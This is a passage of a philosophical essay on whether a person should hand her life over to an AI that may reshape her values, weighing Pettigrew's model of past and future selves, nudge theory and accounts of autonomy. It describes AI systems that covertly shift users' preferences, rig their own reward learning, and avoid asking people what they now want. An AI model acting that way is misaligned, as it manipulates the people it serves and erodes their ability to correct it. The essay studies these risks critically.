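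Suppose Mara rejected Pettigrew's reply and tried to average the two weights. Present Mara, using her own weights, would give her later self a weight of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.54. Later Mara, using hers, would get 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.66. They would still disagree, so they would have to average again, which gives about 0.59 and 0.63. This could go on forever, but both figures would approach 0.62, so the regress would still lead to a definite answer, with delegating worth about 6.9.

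But an AI could easily manipulate this answer. Under repeated averaging, later Mara's final weight is the weight present Mara gives her, divided by the sum of that weight and the weight later Mara gives her earlier self. Here that is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.25), or about 0.62. If the AI persuaded later Mara to give her earlier self only 0.01, later Mara's final weight would rise to about 0.98. If it persuaded her to give that self nothing, present Mara would end up with no weight, despite having given herself 0.6. Pettigrew's reply prevents this by keeping later weights out of the average, so Mara has more reason to accept it than someone whose later weights nobody is trying to influence.

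She still has to predict those later weights if her later self will have decisions to make. Suppose she could take back control after five years of delegation. By Mara's present weights, five years of help followed by independence is worth 6.5, while lifelong delegation is worth 5.2. If the AI would lead her later self to disregard her earlier values and keep delegating, she should decline. She should accept only if her credence that she would take back control is above about 0.62. Her later weights affect this decision by affecting what she would do later, without changing how much each self counts.

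Bernheim and colleagues give another reason to pay attention to later weights. In one version of their model, people choose both their next self's worldview and how flexible that self will be. Someone who is moving gradually towards a happier worldview, but wants their next self to keep the old way of life for now, makes that self as inflexible as the model allows. An AI that wanted Mara to change quickly would have a reason to make her next self more flexible.

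Pettigrew's reply also leaves the present self free to set the weights, which is a problem if the AI already influences that self. He acknowledges that many people have never decided how much their future selves should count, even when they are saving for a pension. If Mara hasn't decided either, she may well ask the AI to help her think about it. One experiment with an AI-generated older self found that a single conversation could make people feel closer to their future selves. The reply stops the regress, but the AI could still influence Mara's decision by shaping her weights before she makes it.

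### Approval that the AI produced

A company selling the AI might say in its favour that nearly all its customers are glad they delegated. If the AI has shaped those customers, it helped produce the approval the company is citing. Whether this circularity is damaging depends on whether the approval serves as evidence, as it does for Harman, or later Mara's utility counts in its own right, as it does for Pettigrew.

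Mara's later approval is evidence that she was treated well only if she would be less likely to give it after being treated badly. In the table above, she began with a credence of 0.5 in mild shaping, and delegating was worth 5.5. If approval were three times as likely after mild shaping as after strong shaping, learning that she would approve would raise that credence to 0.75. Delegating would then be worth 6.25, and she should do it. But she would approve in both cases, and more warmly after strong shaping. Learning that she would approve therefore leaves her credence at 0.5, and delegating is still worth 5.5.

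*Aspiration Traps* gives a social example of the same problem. In a society where nobody gets an education, older people with the usual attitudes would oppose a planner who introduced it, but the young people who received it would thank the planner as adults. Each group approves of the arrangement that shaped its attitudes, so counting approvals would mostly show which arrangement had been in place longer.

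Some of later Mara's testimony could still be good evidence. If the AI had changed her taste in food but couldn't affect how much her back hurt, her report that it hurt less would be useful. Reports from people who knew her before and hadn't dealt with the AI might also help.

The same circularity arises for one account of autonomy. Since nobody chooses all their ends from scratch, many liberals hold that a person is autonomous if they endorse their ends after reflecting on them and how they were formed. Pettigrew notes that someone whom a government nudged into parenthood could pass this test, because they would endorse their new values afterwards. So could a strongly shaped Mara, especially if the AI had also changed how she reflects. Pettigrew still objects to the government's nudge, arguing that an actor with so much power over people's lives shouldn't shape their ends, whether or not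 they later approve.

If later Mara's utility counts because she will live the life, we don't need to infer anything from her approval. In Pettigrew's example of the two novels, the reader's later happiness counts even if they are a poor judge of literature. Similarly, the 12 and 18 in Mara's table measure how much she would value the life she was leading. If strong shaping had gone wrong and left her valuing it at 1, nobody would tell her to ignore that number because the AI had caused it.

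This defence is easiest to accept when the utilities reflect moods or enjoyment. But a utility in Pettigrew's sense measures everything a self values, and later Mara's 18 might mostly reflect her conviction that managed lives are better than independent ones. If such convictions can be true or false, the 18 is partly an estimate of how good the life is, and because the AI produced that estimate, it is unreliable for the same reason that her approval is. Pettigrew can resist this conclusion because he doubts that there are enough facts about value to make such an estimate right or wrong. A reader who believes in those facts should accept that the charge applies to *k* itself, at least where *k* reflects her judgement rather than her enjoyment.

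## Should a later self count for less because an AI produced its values?

A rule based on value distance treats welcome and unwelcome changes of the same size alike. Joel, another invented character, has never cared for music. He could spend his evenings with an AI tutor that would teach him the piano and explain what he was hearing. He now values a life with the lessons at 2 and his present life at 6, but after the lessons he would value the musical life at 10. These are the same numbers as Mara's when *k* is 10. If each of them gives the later self a weight of 0.6, the lessons and delegation are each worth 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 10 = 6.8, so Joel should take the lessons and Mara should delegate.

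Many people would approve of the lessons but worry about the delegation. The utilities can't account for that difference, so a rule that reflects it has to depend on where the later values came from.

### Giving AI-shaped selves no weight

The simplest rule of this kind gives AI-shaped selves a weight of zero. Delegating is then worth 2 to Mara whatever *k* is, so an AI would gain nothing by raising *k*. But the lessons are also worth only 2 to Joel, so under this rule he should refuse them.

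The rule also ignores harm to the later self. Suppose Mara wanted to delegate and valued the delegated life at 7, but the AI would leave her hating that life and valuing it at 0. If her later self has a weight of 0.6, delegating is worth 2.8 and she should keep control. If her later self has a weight of zero, delegating is worth 7 and she should delegate. The rule would disregard later Mara because of something the AI did to her, even though she would have to live with the result.

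The rule's scope is also unclear. A later self is AI-shaped if its values result even partly from what an AI did, so anyone who reads novels that an AI recommended could qualify. If AI systems choose the news and teach in the schools, Mara's later selves will be AI-shaped even if she keeps control. Her present self may be too, and if every self had a weight of zero, the weights couldn't sum to 1. A cut-off would avoid this, but a tiny difference in influence could then decide whether a self counted fully or not at all.

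### The values she would have had without the AI

Another rule keeps the later self's weight but replaces her utilities with the ones she would have had without the AI. Suppose Mara would have grown more willing to accept help as she aged, and would have valued a delegated life at 5. If her later self has a weight of 1/4, delegating is worth ¾ × 2 + ¼ × 5 = 2.75, against 6 for keeping control. A higher weight wouldn't change the decision, because both selves value delegating at less than 6.

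Unlike a rule based on distance, this one allows for ordinary growth. If failing health would have led Mara to value a delegated life at 9 anyway, the rule counts the 9, and at a weight of 0.6 delegating is worth 6.2. The rule also covers an AI that stops someone from changing. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop abstract, argues that AI should neither cause illegitimate changes of value nor prevent legitimate ones. Suppose Mara already loved being managed and would normally have tired of it by 50, but the AI kept her away from anyone who might unsettle her. Her values would stay the same, so a rule based on distance would give no reason to discount them.

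Replacing her utilities can still hide harm. If keen Mara would have kept valuing the delegated life at 7 without the AI's influence, the rule uses that 7 instead of the 0 she would actually give it. A more cautious version would use the lower number, which is 0 for keen Mara and 5 for the original one.

Joel's case is still a problem. Without the tutor he would have gone on valuing the musical life at 2, so under either version of the rule he should refuse the lessons. If we compared him instead with a Joel who had a good human teacher and came to value that life at 9, the lessons would be worth 6.2 and he should take them. But we would choose that comparison because we already approve of human teachers, and we were supposed to use the rule to decide which influences to approve of.

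There may be no suitable comparison for Mara. "Without the AI" might mean that she used a rival system, as all her friends do, or that nobody had AI. She might have come to value delegation at 9 with the rival system and at 5 in a society without AI. At a weight of 0.6, delegating is worth 6.2 on the first comparison and 3.8 on the second. In a society without AI she might also have had a different education, job and friends, and it isn't clear why that woman's values should decide anything for Mara.

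Asking Mara what she would have wanted may not help either. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people partly construct their preferences while answering questions about them. For example, people like a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. So Mara's answer might depend on who asked her and how.

### Reward learning that an AI can't influence

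Engineers have tried a similar substitution inside the AI to remove its incentive to change people. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies systems that learn what to aim for while they act. Such a system may be able to influence what it learns.

The main example Armstrong and colleagues give is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. Becoming a banker is easier, so a child with that goal gets a reward of 10, while a child who wants to be a doctor gets 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask. They call this kind of learning riggable. If the parents are bound to agree, asking either one only reveals a fact that the child can't change, and the learning is uninfluenceable.

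They also define a weaker property, unriggable, which means that nothing the system does changes the goal it can expect to end up with. Unriggable learning can still be manipulated. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can change its goal to having the other side win. There is still an even chance that its goal will be a win for white, so the learning is unriggable, but the program now only has to lose, which is much easier.

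A system with riggable learning may accept a certain loss to get an easier goal. For example, a child's goal might depend on which parent the child asks, with 10 points available after asking the mother and 1 after asking the father. Even if asking the mother loses the child 1 point whatever the goal, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is better than 1.

The AI may also avoid asking what a person wants. In one simulation, a program could predict that both parents would say "doctor" if asked for its goal. Until it asked, it treated "doctor" and "banker" as equally likely goals, so it pursued the banker's money without asking, for an expected reward of 4.9. Under the goal its parents would have given it, its reward was −0.1. An AI that Mara rewarded for satisfying her might have a similar reason not to ask whether she still wanted it to run her life.

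Armstrong and colleagues propose a remedy that can make any such learning uninfluenceable. They imagine telling a machine to pursue the goal people would have written in an envelope an hour from now if they hadn't turned it on. The machine could put its own note in the envelope, but it would learn nothing from that note about what the people would have written. Mara's AI could similarly aim for whatever she would have wanted if she had never switched it on, and it would then gain nothing by raising *k*.

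This remedy needs the same baseline as the rule for people, and it also makes the AI hard to correct. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process people can modify while the system is running will almost certainly be riggable, so people would have to settle a great deal in advance. If Mara changed her mind in ten years, telling her AI would require the kind of access that the remedy rules out.

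### Ignoring effects that pass through preferences

An AI can raise its score by more than one route. A recommender may get more clicks by finding better articles or by making its readers' tastes more predictable. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose scoring only the effects that don't pass through parts of the world they call delicate. Something is delicate if it is hard to say what we want for it and if deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. People's preferences are their main example.

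In simplified form, the score for an action *a* is

U(*a*, *Z*(*ā*)),

where *ā* is a default action and *Z*(*ā*) is the course that the person's preferences would take if the AI did *ā*. The AI gets credit for everything else that *a* changes, but it has to calculate as though the preferences would follow their default course.

In the paper's simplest example, which doesn't involve preferences, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates as though the person will stay on the path whatever it does, so it expects to gain nothing by pushing and takes the long way.

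Suppose Mara's AI had this objective, and the default was to leave part of each week open. In an earlier example, she valued an open year at 6 and a fully scheduled year at 2 before scheduling changed her values. The AI would score every scheduled year at 2, so it would leave part of each week open however far ahead it planned.

Mara's AI could still adapt to her if she changed for other reasons. In the illustration, if the person falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short way. Likewise, if a friend taught Mara to enjoy a full diary, her AI could start filling it. But Farquhar and colleagues also describe an agent that acts at random a tenth of the time, and if it pushes the person in by mistake, it takes the short way too. Mara's AI would likewise serve whatever tastes it had given her by mistake. The objective removes the AI's reason to change her, but it doesn't reduce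 the weight of a self the AI has already changed.

Such changes might be common. Farquhar and colleagues tested the objective on a simulated recommender with ten types of user, who became more interested in whatever they were shown. The new objective slowed the drift in users' tastes, and the recommendations were about as accurate as before. But tastes drifted somewhat even when the recommender chose articles at random, and they drifted faster when it predicted well, because it then showed each user the same topics more often.

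Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive is safe only for things that are stable, meaning that side effects on them are unlikely to be bad. They suggest that political opinions may be fairly stable because people hear from many sides. Mara's preferences would probably be less stable if one system arranged all her days.

The designers would also have to choose the default action and observe people's preferences well enough to predict how those preferences would develop under it. Experiments generally couldn't measure effects along particular routes beyond a single step, so the designers would have to rely on simulations or further assumptions.

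Deciding which preferences are delicate is an ethical choice, but it gives designers a way to handle Joel's case. They could treat his opinion of how much he needs a tutor as delicate, but not his taste in music. The tutor could then teach him to love music with no incentive to make him dependent on the tutor. An AI that ran Mara's whole life would affect nearly everything she cares about, so its designers would find it much harder to say which changes it could safely aim for.

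Later work has focused more on which changes are acceptable. Derek's case in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* showed that relying on the values people would have had without the AI can still do harm. The role-based standards that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour would help in Joel's case, because a music teacher is supposed to change what pupils can enjoy.

### Judging how the change came about

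A process rule gives a later self its ordinary weight if its values changed through reasons and information the person could inspect, and if the person would endorse the change knowing how it happened. Otherwise, the later self gets less weight.

Philosophers have looked for this kind of distinction in debates about adaptive preferences, which people form because of what they believe they can't have. The social theorist Jon Elster illustrated them with Aesop's fox, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, agrees with Elster that such preferences undermine autonomy but thinks Elster failed to explain why. Elster approved of character planning, in which people who know their limits deliberately learn to want what they can have. Character planning can look much like forming adaptive preferences, since in both cases people adjust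 their wants to their options.

Elster noted that sour grapes usually involve thinking less of what is out of reach, while character planning usually involves thinking more of what is available. For Mara, *k* would rise if she came to think more highly of the delegated life, but not if she only decided that independence was overrated. Her higher opinion of the delegated life could come from honest character planning or from manipulation. Colburn points out that Elster's contrast is only a tendency, so we can't use it to determine which of these has taken place.

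Colburn's test is whether the influence on a preference was covert. It isn't enough that the preference formed unconsciously, because hunger and tiredness also form that way. A preference has a covert explanation if that explanation would stop being true once the person knew about it. Suppose a cinema flashes adverts for ice cream too briefly for anyone to notice, and a viewer starts to want some. The viewer thinks they want it because it is delicious. If they learned about the adverts, they might reject the desire or find their own reasons for it, but the adverts alone would no longer explain it.

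Joel's love of music could pass this test. The tutor might play him a fugue and point out where the second voice takes up the tune. If asked why he liked the piece, Joel could give that reason, and it would be a large part of the true explanation. Mara might fail it if the AI had secretly arranged for things to go wrong whenever she made a decision herself. She would say she had learned to trust good management, but she wouldn't if she knew what the AI had done.

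The test misses some kinds of influence. Some influences work even on people who know about them, as gambling often does, and an AI could rely on habit in the same way. It could also give Mara many true reasons for staying with it and none for leaving. Colburn claims only that independence requires the absence of covert influence, and leaves open whether it requires anything else.

Colburn (2015), in *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective*, goes further and argues that satisfying a preference improves someone's life only if the preference has no covert explanation. That would support giving no weight to the part of *k* that came from covert influence, while still counting the rest of later Mara's utility. Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, disputes the starting point, replying that Colburn's argument doesn't show anything to be wrong with covertly formed preferences.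 A viewer who wanted ice cream because of the adverts may still enjoy eating it.

The other half of the process rule, whether the person would endorse the change, comes from theories of autonomy. Gerald Dworkin defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order preferences. Marilyn Friedman described a woman raised to want to be obedient, who hates washing the dishes and wishes she didn't. Dworkin's definition seems to favour her wish to be obedient, although that wish is the one we have reason to distrust. Dworkin also required that nothing have subverted the person's powers of reflection, but he gave no general account of which influences do so.

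John Christman looked at the history of a desire instead. On his view, as Mele (1993) describes it in *History and Personal Autonomy*, people are autonomous with respect to a desire only if they didn't resist its development when they paid attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if they had paid attention. Christman added that the lack of resistance must not come from something that inhibits reflection. This test suits a gradual change like Mara's, because she could be content at the end even if she would have resisted the change had she paid attention to it as it happened.

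Pettigrew points out that theories that base autonomy on endorsement have to say when a person must endorse a preference. If endorsing it while they have it is enough, an addict may count as autonomous. If they must have endorsed it beforehand, many new parents don't count as autonomous, because they didn't endorse parental preferences before the child arrived. He also asks whether autonomy belongs to each self or to the person as a whole. If an AI followed present Mara's orders and refused to let her later self dismiss it, it would restrict that later self but might carry out a plan that Mara as a whole person had made.

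Asking about the process instead of the result avoids part of the timing problem. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish people's preferences about what they want from their preferences about how those wants are formed, which they call preference-change preferences. Joel doesn't yet care for music, but he may be happy to let patient teaching change his mind. A prospective parent may feel the same about coming to love a child. Mara could accept being changed by good conversation but object to being changed by an AI that edited her diary. Her preferences about the process could also change later, though, so part of the timing problem remains.

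Franklin and colleagues also stress that behaviour shapes preferences as well as expressing them. This makes it demanding to require that preferences change through reasons and information. Mara's AI could change her tastes just by deciding how she spent her evenings, without telling her anything she could check. Joel would also come to like some pieces because he had practised them for months, and few people would object. A sensible process rule therefore has to allow some influence through habit, at least when the person knows about it and can stop.

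Because Pettigrew's formula allows weights to vary from state to state, Mara can apply a process rule before she knows how the AI will behave. If the change happened openly, her later self would get a weight of 0.6 and delegating would be worth 6.8. If it happened covertly, she could give that self's approval no weight, and delegating would be worth 2. She would prefer delegating only if her credence that the process would be open were more than 4/4.8, or about 0.83. Joel might reasonably be that confident, because he can stop the lessons at any time and talk to other people about what he is learning.

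Mara could also apply the rule to parts of her later utility. Suppose it rose by 8 points, with 3 from sleeping better, 2 from seeing more of her friends and 3 from quietly losing her ambitions. If only the last part failed the test, her later self would count as valuing the delegated life at 7, and delegating would be worth 5. This assumes she could separate the causes and add up their effects, which would be hard in practice. She should still count any losses in full, because misery is just as bad when an AI causes it.

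### All values have outside causes

A defender of delegation could object to any of these rules by arguing that nobody chooses their values from scratch. Mara may love independence because of her parents, her school and the films she watched as a teenager. If outside causes reduce a self's weight, they should reduce her present self's weight too. Deliberate shaping isn't unusual either. Kanwal and Tran note that moral education aims to form people's desires and that public health services try to change what smokers want.

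Some defenders of origin-based rules reply that an AI would shape Mara on purpose, but good teachers also change people on purpose. A carelessly designed recommender can also change people without anyone intending it. Intent seems to matter more when the shaper uses a changed preference as a means to something else. Joel's tutor wants him to love music, while an AI rewarded for satisfaction might change Mara only because her satisfaction raises its score.

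Another reply appeals to the shaper's interests. The company that sold Mara the AI would profit if she came to dread managing without it, whether or not that was good for her. The tutor's company also wants Joel to keep paying, so the two cases differ in degree. They would differ less if Mara's company earned just as much when a customer left.

The cases differ more clearly in how much power the influencer has. Joel's tutor influences him for a few hours a week, and his friends can tell him if he is becoming a bore. Mara's AI could control her news, the people she sees and her daily routine, leaving little that could correct it. Pettigrew's objection to a government that nudges people into parenthood also rests on the government's power. Parents have enormous power over what their children come to value, but they have duties to their children, and their power shrinks as the children grow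 up, whereas permanent delegation to an AI has no such end.

Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, accepts that no preference is fully self-created and asks whether the way a preference was shaped wronged the person. He discusses a woman in an oppressive society who prefers to go hungry for her husband's benefit. She may endorse that preference completely, even after reflecting on how she came to have it, so he thinks theories based on endorsement wrongly count it as autonomous. In his view, a preference is less autonomous if injustice towards the person helped to shape it in the right sort of way.

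The last condition excludes cases where the injustice was incidental to how the preference developed. If kidnappers locked someone in a room with a piano for years, the prisoner might come to love playing it and still love it after being released. Enoch doesn't think the kidnapping, though a grave injustice, makes that love less autonomous. But an unjustly produced preference lacks autonomy even if it is better than the one it replaced, so an AI that cured Mara of snobbery by deceiving her would still have undermined her autonomy.

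Enoch treats autonomy as a matter of degree, which depends on how serious the injustice was and how large a part it played in forming the preference. Mara could use these two factors to decide how far to reduce a later self's weight, but they could also reduce her present self's weight. If she prizes independence because a cruel father punished her for asking for help, that preference also has an unjust origin, and the case for keeping control would be weaker.

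His account gives less guidance about an AI that treats Mara well. He requires the injustice to be something other than the damage to autonomy it is meant to explain, since the account would otherwise be circular. Lying to Mara or breaking a promise to her would qualify. But if the AI kept its word and she agreed to everything it did, it might have done her no injustice, even if it changed her completely. She would then need to appeal to the AI's interests or its power over her to justify giving her later self less weight.

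## Is it enough that the person would approve both before and after?

Philosophers and lawyers have already argued about the government as a powerful actor that may change what people want. Governments sometimes try to improve people's choices by changing how the options appear, without forbidding any of them. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein called this a nudge in their 2008 book *Nudge*. For example, a library cafeteria might list its healthy dishes first, or an employer might enrol staff in a pension plan unless they opt out.

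### Better off, as judged by themselves

Thaler and Sunstein held that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". In Pettigrew's paraphrase, a nudge is legitimate if the person would assent to it afterwards under ideal conditions, with all the relevant evidence, unlimited time to reflect and no biases. Nobody asks the person under these conditions, so the nudger has to work out what they would say. The nudger must also consider whether the person would be glad to have been nudged, because some people would rather make their own mistakes and might resent the nudge even if they like their pension.

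The test suits people who already know what they want. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, compares a good nudge to a GPS device, which picks the route but leaves the destination to the driver. In one of his examples, Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medicine but sometimes forgets, so his doctor sends him text messages, which he is very glad to get.

Thomas is a harder case. He is seriously ill and can't decide whether to have an operation. His doctor advises him to have it, stressing how much he has to lose otherwise, and he agrees. If the doctor had advised against it in the same way, he would have agreed with that too. Sunstein accepts that Thomas will think himself better off after either nudge, and that choosing between them requires some direct assessment of his welfare. The test still rules out nudges that people would dislike afterwards. But Sunstein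 admits that this may not be entirely comforting, and recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the broken hero loves Big Brother.

In 2019 L. A. Paul and Sunstein applied this worry to transformative choices. Suppose a government nudges someone who prefers a child-free life into adopting. They come to love the child and are glad of the nudge, so it passes the test. But the nudge produced the values by which they now approve of it. The government is applying "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning on the person's behalf, and Pettigrew points out that such reasoning could excuse a long campaign of subliminal messages or emotional blackmail. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, conclude that the test gives no unique answer for such choices, because people may be happy either way.

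A company that nudged Mara into delegating would easily pass the test. Once the AI had shaped her preferences, she would be glad of the nudge, even if the AI had only turned her against independence.

Real approval can also mislead because people may approve of conversations that risk harming them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, for signs that it might distort users' beliefs or value judgements, or lead them to act against their values. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these harms got higher ratings than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs.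 Ratings were below average where users had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message the AI had written, and many of these users said they regretted it.

The people who rate conversations may not be typical, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. The ratings don't refute Thaler and Sunstein's test, because its ideal judge would have no false beliefs, but they do show that a company can't use customer satisfaction in place of that judge. Correcting Mara's beliefs wouldn't restore her old values, so even the ideal judge would approve of delegation if her values had changed enough.

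### Asking at both times

An obvious repair is to require approval before the nudge as well as after it. The person who preferred a child-free life would then refuse beforehand, and the nudge would fail. Pettigrew argues that this repair is still inadequate, using two versions of the adoption case:

| | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy Parent, before choosing | 12 | 8 |
| Happy Parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
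| Unhappy Parent, before choosing | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

In both versions, a person who doesn't adopt keeps their earlier values. In Unhappy Parent, the person prefers parenthood both before adopting, by 128 to 120, and after, by 12 to 8, so a nudge towards adopting passes the test. Yet it leads to a life they value at 12 instead of one they would have valued at 120. Asking each self which life it prefers can't reveal this loss, because becoming a parent makes the person value both lives less without changing which one they prefer.

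Pettigrew's revised test instead counts a nudge as legitimate if the option it promotes has the higher global utility for the person both before and after the choice. Suppose the present self always gets ¾ of the weight. For Happy Parent, adopting is worth ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38 before the choice and ¼ × 8 + ¾ × 128 = 98 afterwards. Staying child-free is worth 12 both times, so a nudge towards adopting passes. For Unhappy Parent, adopting is worth ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99 before the choice and ¼ × 128 + ¾ × 12 = 41 afterwards. Staying child-free is worth 120 both times, so the nudge fails.

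The second check can protect a later self whom the earlier self neglects. If Unhappy Parent gave the present self 0.95 of the weight before choosing, adopting would be worth 122.2 and pass the first check, but it would still fail the second, where it would be worth 41.

Pettigrew began by saying it seemed wrong for a government to nudge a contented child-free person into parenthood, but his own test allows it with Happy Parent's numbers. He can reply that this person's global utilities already favour adopting, so the nudge serves goals they already have. That won't satisfy someone who objects to governments setting out to change what citizens care about.

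The same problem is worse for Mara. Suppose *k* is 20 and her present self gets 3/4 of the weight. Before she chooses, delegating is worth ¾ × 2 + ¼ × 20 = 6.5, against 6 for keeping control. After she delegates, her AI-shaped self gets 3/4 of the weight, and delegating is worth ¼ × 2 + ¾ × 20 = 15.5, still against 6. A nudge towards delegating therefore passes both checks. The simpler repair would have ruled out the nudge, because by her present values alone she prefers keeping control by 6 to 2.

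Requiring approval afterward as well as before adds nothing here, because any nudge that passes the first check will also pass the second. With these weights, a nudge passes the first check if *k* is above 18, and raising the later self's weight from 1/4 to 3/4 increases the value of delegating whenever *k* is above 2. If a company's AI would bring *k* to 15, delegating would be worth 5.25 and the nudge would fail. The company could get it to pass by making the AI shape its customers more strongly. Weights that fell with value distance could prevent this. Under the fast rule tested earlier, delegating is worth about 4.9 to Mara when *k* is 20, so the nudge fails.

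Another option is to require approval by both local and global utilities at both times. That would let Mara's present self veto the company's nudge. A veto seemed too strict as a rule for her own choices, because it would also stop Joel from taking up music. It is less of a problem as a rule for other people's nudges, since Joel could still choose the lessons himself and the veto would only stop a tutoring company from deciding for him. But it would also block some nudges that people's own global utilities support, such as the one that leads Happy Parent to adopt.

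### Weights that are unknown or unset

A nudger who applies the revised test has to know the person's weights. Pettigrew thinks learning them is difficult but possible, and that they already matter for ordinary pension nudges. Whether to nudge someone into paying in £200 a month instead of £140 depends partly on how much weight they give their retired self. The evidence includes what the person says, how they have chosen before, and what other people say and do. For example, if most people give less weight to selves they don't identify with, someone who says they can't recognise themselves in the parent they would become probably gives that parent little weight.

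An AI assistant would have much more of this evidence about Mara than any government. But if the assistant had advised her for a year, some of her recent choices would reflect its advice, so it would be partly studying its own influence.

The AI might also decide that Mara's weights were irrational. Suppose *k* is 12 and she gives her later self 1/4 of the weight, which makes delegating worth 4.5. If the AI treated that weight as a bias and "corrected" it to 1/2, delegating would be worth 7. Pettigrew says that nudgers should nearly always use the person's own conception of rationality. One exception is when that conception rests on misleading evidence, such as a bogus expert's advice, and the person would drop it after seeing the real arguments.

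Such corrections are central to a current dispute about AI. Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, proposes AI-powered "Choice Engines" that help people overcome biases and poor information while leaving them free to choose otherwise. In the Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, Brendan McCord replies that the engine would have to decide what counts as a bias, so it would define the ideal chooser whose wishes it claimed to serve. Over time, he argues, the person would come to want whatever it recommended. Pettigrew's rule would forbid an engine from imposing its own idea of rationality, but once a person had adopted that idea, there would be no different one left for the rule to protect.

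Many people have never set any weights. Pettigrew treats a nudge differently depending on whether the weights the person would have set support it. Say *k* is 20, so that delegating is better if later Mara has more than about 0.22 of the weight. If Mara would settle on 0.3 after thinking it over, delegating would be worth 7.4, and a nudge towards it would only lead her to the choice she would have made on reflection. If she would settle on 0.2, delegating would be worth 5.6, and a company that nudged her towards it would be setting her ends for her.

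Pettigrew considers two objections to nudging people towards ends they would have set. The first is that the evidence about what they would have set would usually be statistical, perhaps showing that most people like Mara choose about 0.3, and relying on it may seem to deny that she is free to choose otherwise. He answers that we can predict someone will prefer an hour of pleasure to an hour of pain without denying their freedom, because people often choose alike when they have good reasons. The second is that Mara would have reached 0.3 for her own reasons, whereas a nudge would give her the same ends without those reasons. Pettigrew observes that every nudged decision has this defect, and leaves open whether it matters more when the nudge affects someone's ends.

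A more serious difficulty is that there may be no fact about what Mara would have set. The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects to Thaler and Sunstein's standard, arguing that people lack a stable ranking of their options and construct their preferences when they face a choice. Thomas had no settled view of the operation until his doctor framed it. Similarly, Mara might choose 0.2 after a weekend with her sister and 0.3 after a weekend with the AI. The company could then arrange for her to reflect with the AI and truthfully say that she would have chosen 0.3 on reflection.

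### Power over someone's ends

If endorsement on reflection is enough for autonomy, then autonomy can't explain what is wrong with a nudge that settles Mara's open ends, since she may well endorse her new ends afterwards. Pettigrew therefore bases his objection on who does the nudging. A government that shapes its citizens' ends abuses its power, as it would by putting party propaganda in schools. Some liberals would forbid this on principle. Others would say that giving a government such power is likely to end badly by the citizens' existing standards.

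He suggests that the objection may apply to any actor "with very significant power over my life", which could include an AI system or the company behind it. One could resist this extension because companies can't tax or imprison people, their customers can usually leave, and advertisers have always tried to change what people want. Some people also think governments must be neutral between ways of life because they act in every citizen's name, but that reason doesn't apply to companies.

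These differences matter less after a permanent delegation. Mara couldn't leave, and her AI would control more of her day than most governments do. The AI would also be harder to hold to account. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, argues that personalised nudges undermine public scrutiny because people no longer share an experience they can discuss. Parents can read a school's textbooks and complain together about propaganda, but if the AI treated every customer differently, Mara's neighbour might see nothing like what she saw.

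The prediction that such power will end badly may apply even more strongly to companies. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes how an AI's answer could be accurate and balanced and still steer a user towards something that earns the company money. A system could go further and gradually change the user's preferences. The paper classifies these possibilities without measuring how often they happen, but it identifies a motive that could persist even if everything Mara heard was true. *Libertarian Paternalism and the Problem of Preference Architecture* bases the case for paternalism partly on democratic deliberation, a defence that governments have but companies lack, since Mara has no vote in how the company designs its AI.

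Removing the company would only partly help. Koralus asks whose agent an AI is, noting that few people would buy one that showed them gruesome warnings whenever they wanted a soda. An AI that Mara owned and instructed would have no shareholders to please. But Koralus also warns that an AI involved in a wide range of decisions could change the standards people use to judge their choices, including the choice to keep using it, and an AI that served only Mara could do this too.

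Sunstein wants legal safeguards against manipulative and self-interested uses of AI, and relies on people remaining free to reject its advice. McCord doubts that this freedom will be worth much if people stop practising judgement. The essay cites an experiment in which high-school students using ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice work but 17% lower on exams taken without it. This shows that people can fail to learn a skill when an AI does the work, but not that they lose the ability to decide what matters to them. The dispute matters less in Mara's case, because permanent delegation would remove her freedom to reject the AI's decisions.

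### Possible safeguards

Mara could write down her weights before anyone tries to sell her the AI. Then the company couldn't supply them for her, and she would have a record if her memory of them changed. There is some evidence that people stand by what they have written. *PRISM-X* (2026) showed 530 people their own descriptions, from about 22 months earlier, of how they wanted an AI to behave, and 92% agreed that these still represented their preferences. But it is easy to agree with one's own words when rereading them, and no AI had been running these people's lives in the meantime.

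But a written weight makes a rough guess binding. If Mara writes 1/4, delegating is better when *k* is above 18, and if she writes 1/5, *k* must be above 22. If *k* is 20, the rest of her life depends on a difference between weights that few people could justify. Neither weight would stop the AI from raising *k*. She could also count any value above 12 as 12, so that delegating could never be worth more than 4.5 at a weight of 1/4. But a similar cap would have kept Happy Parent from a life they would have loved.

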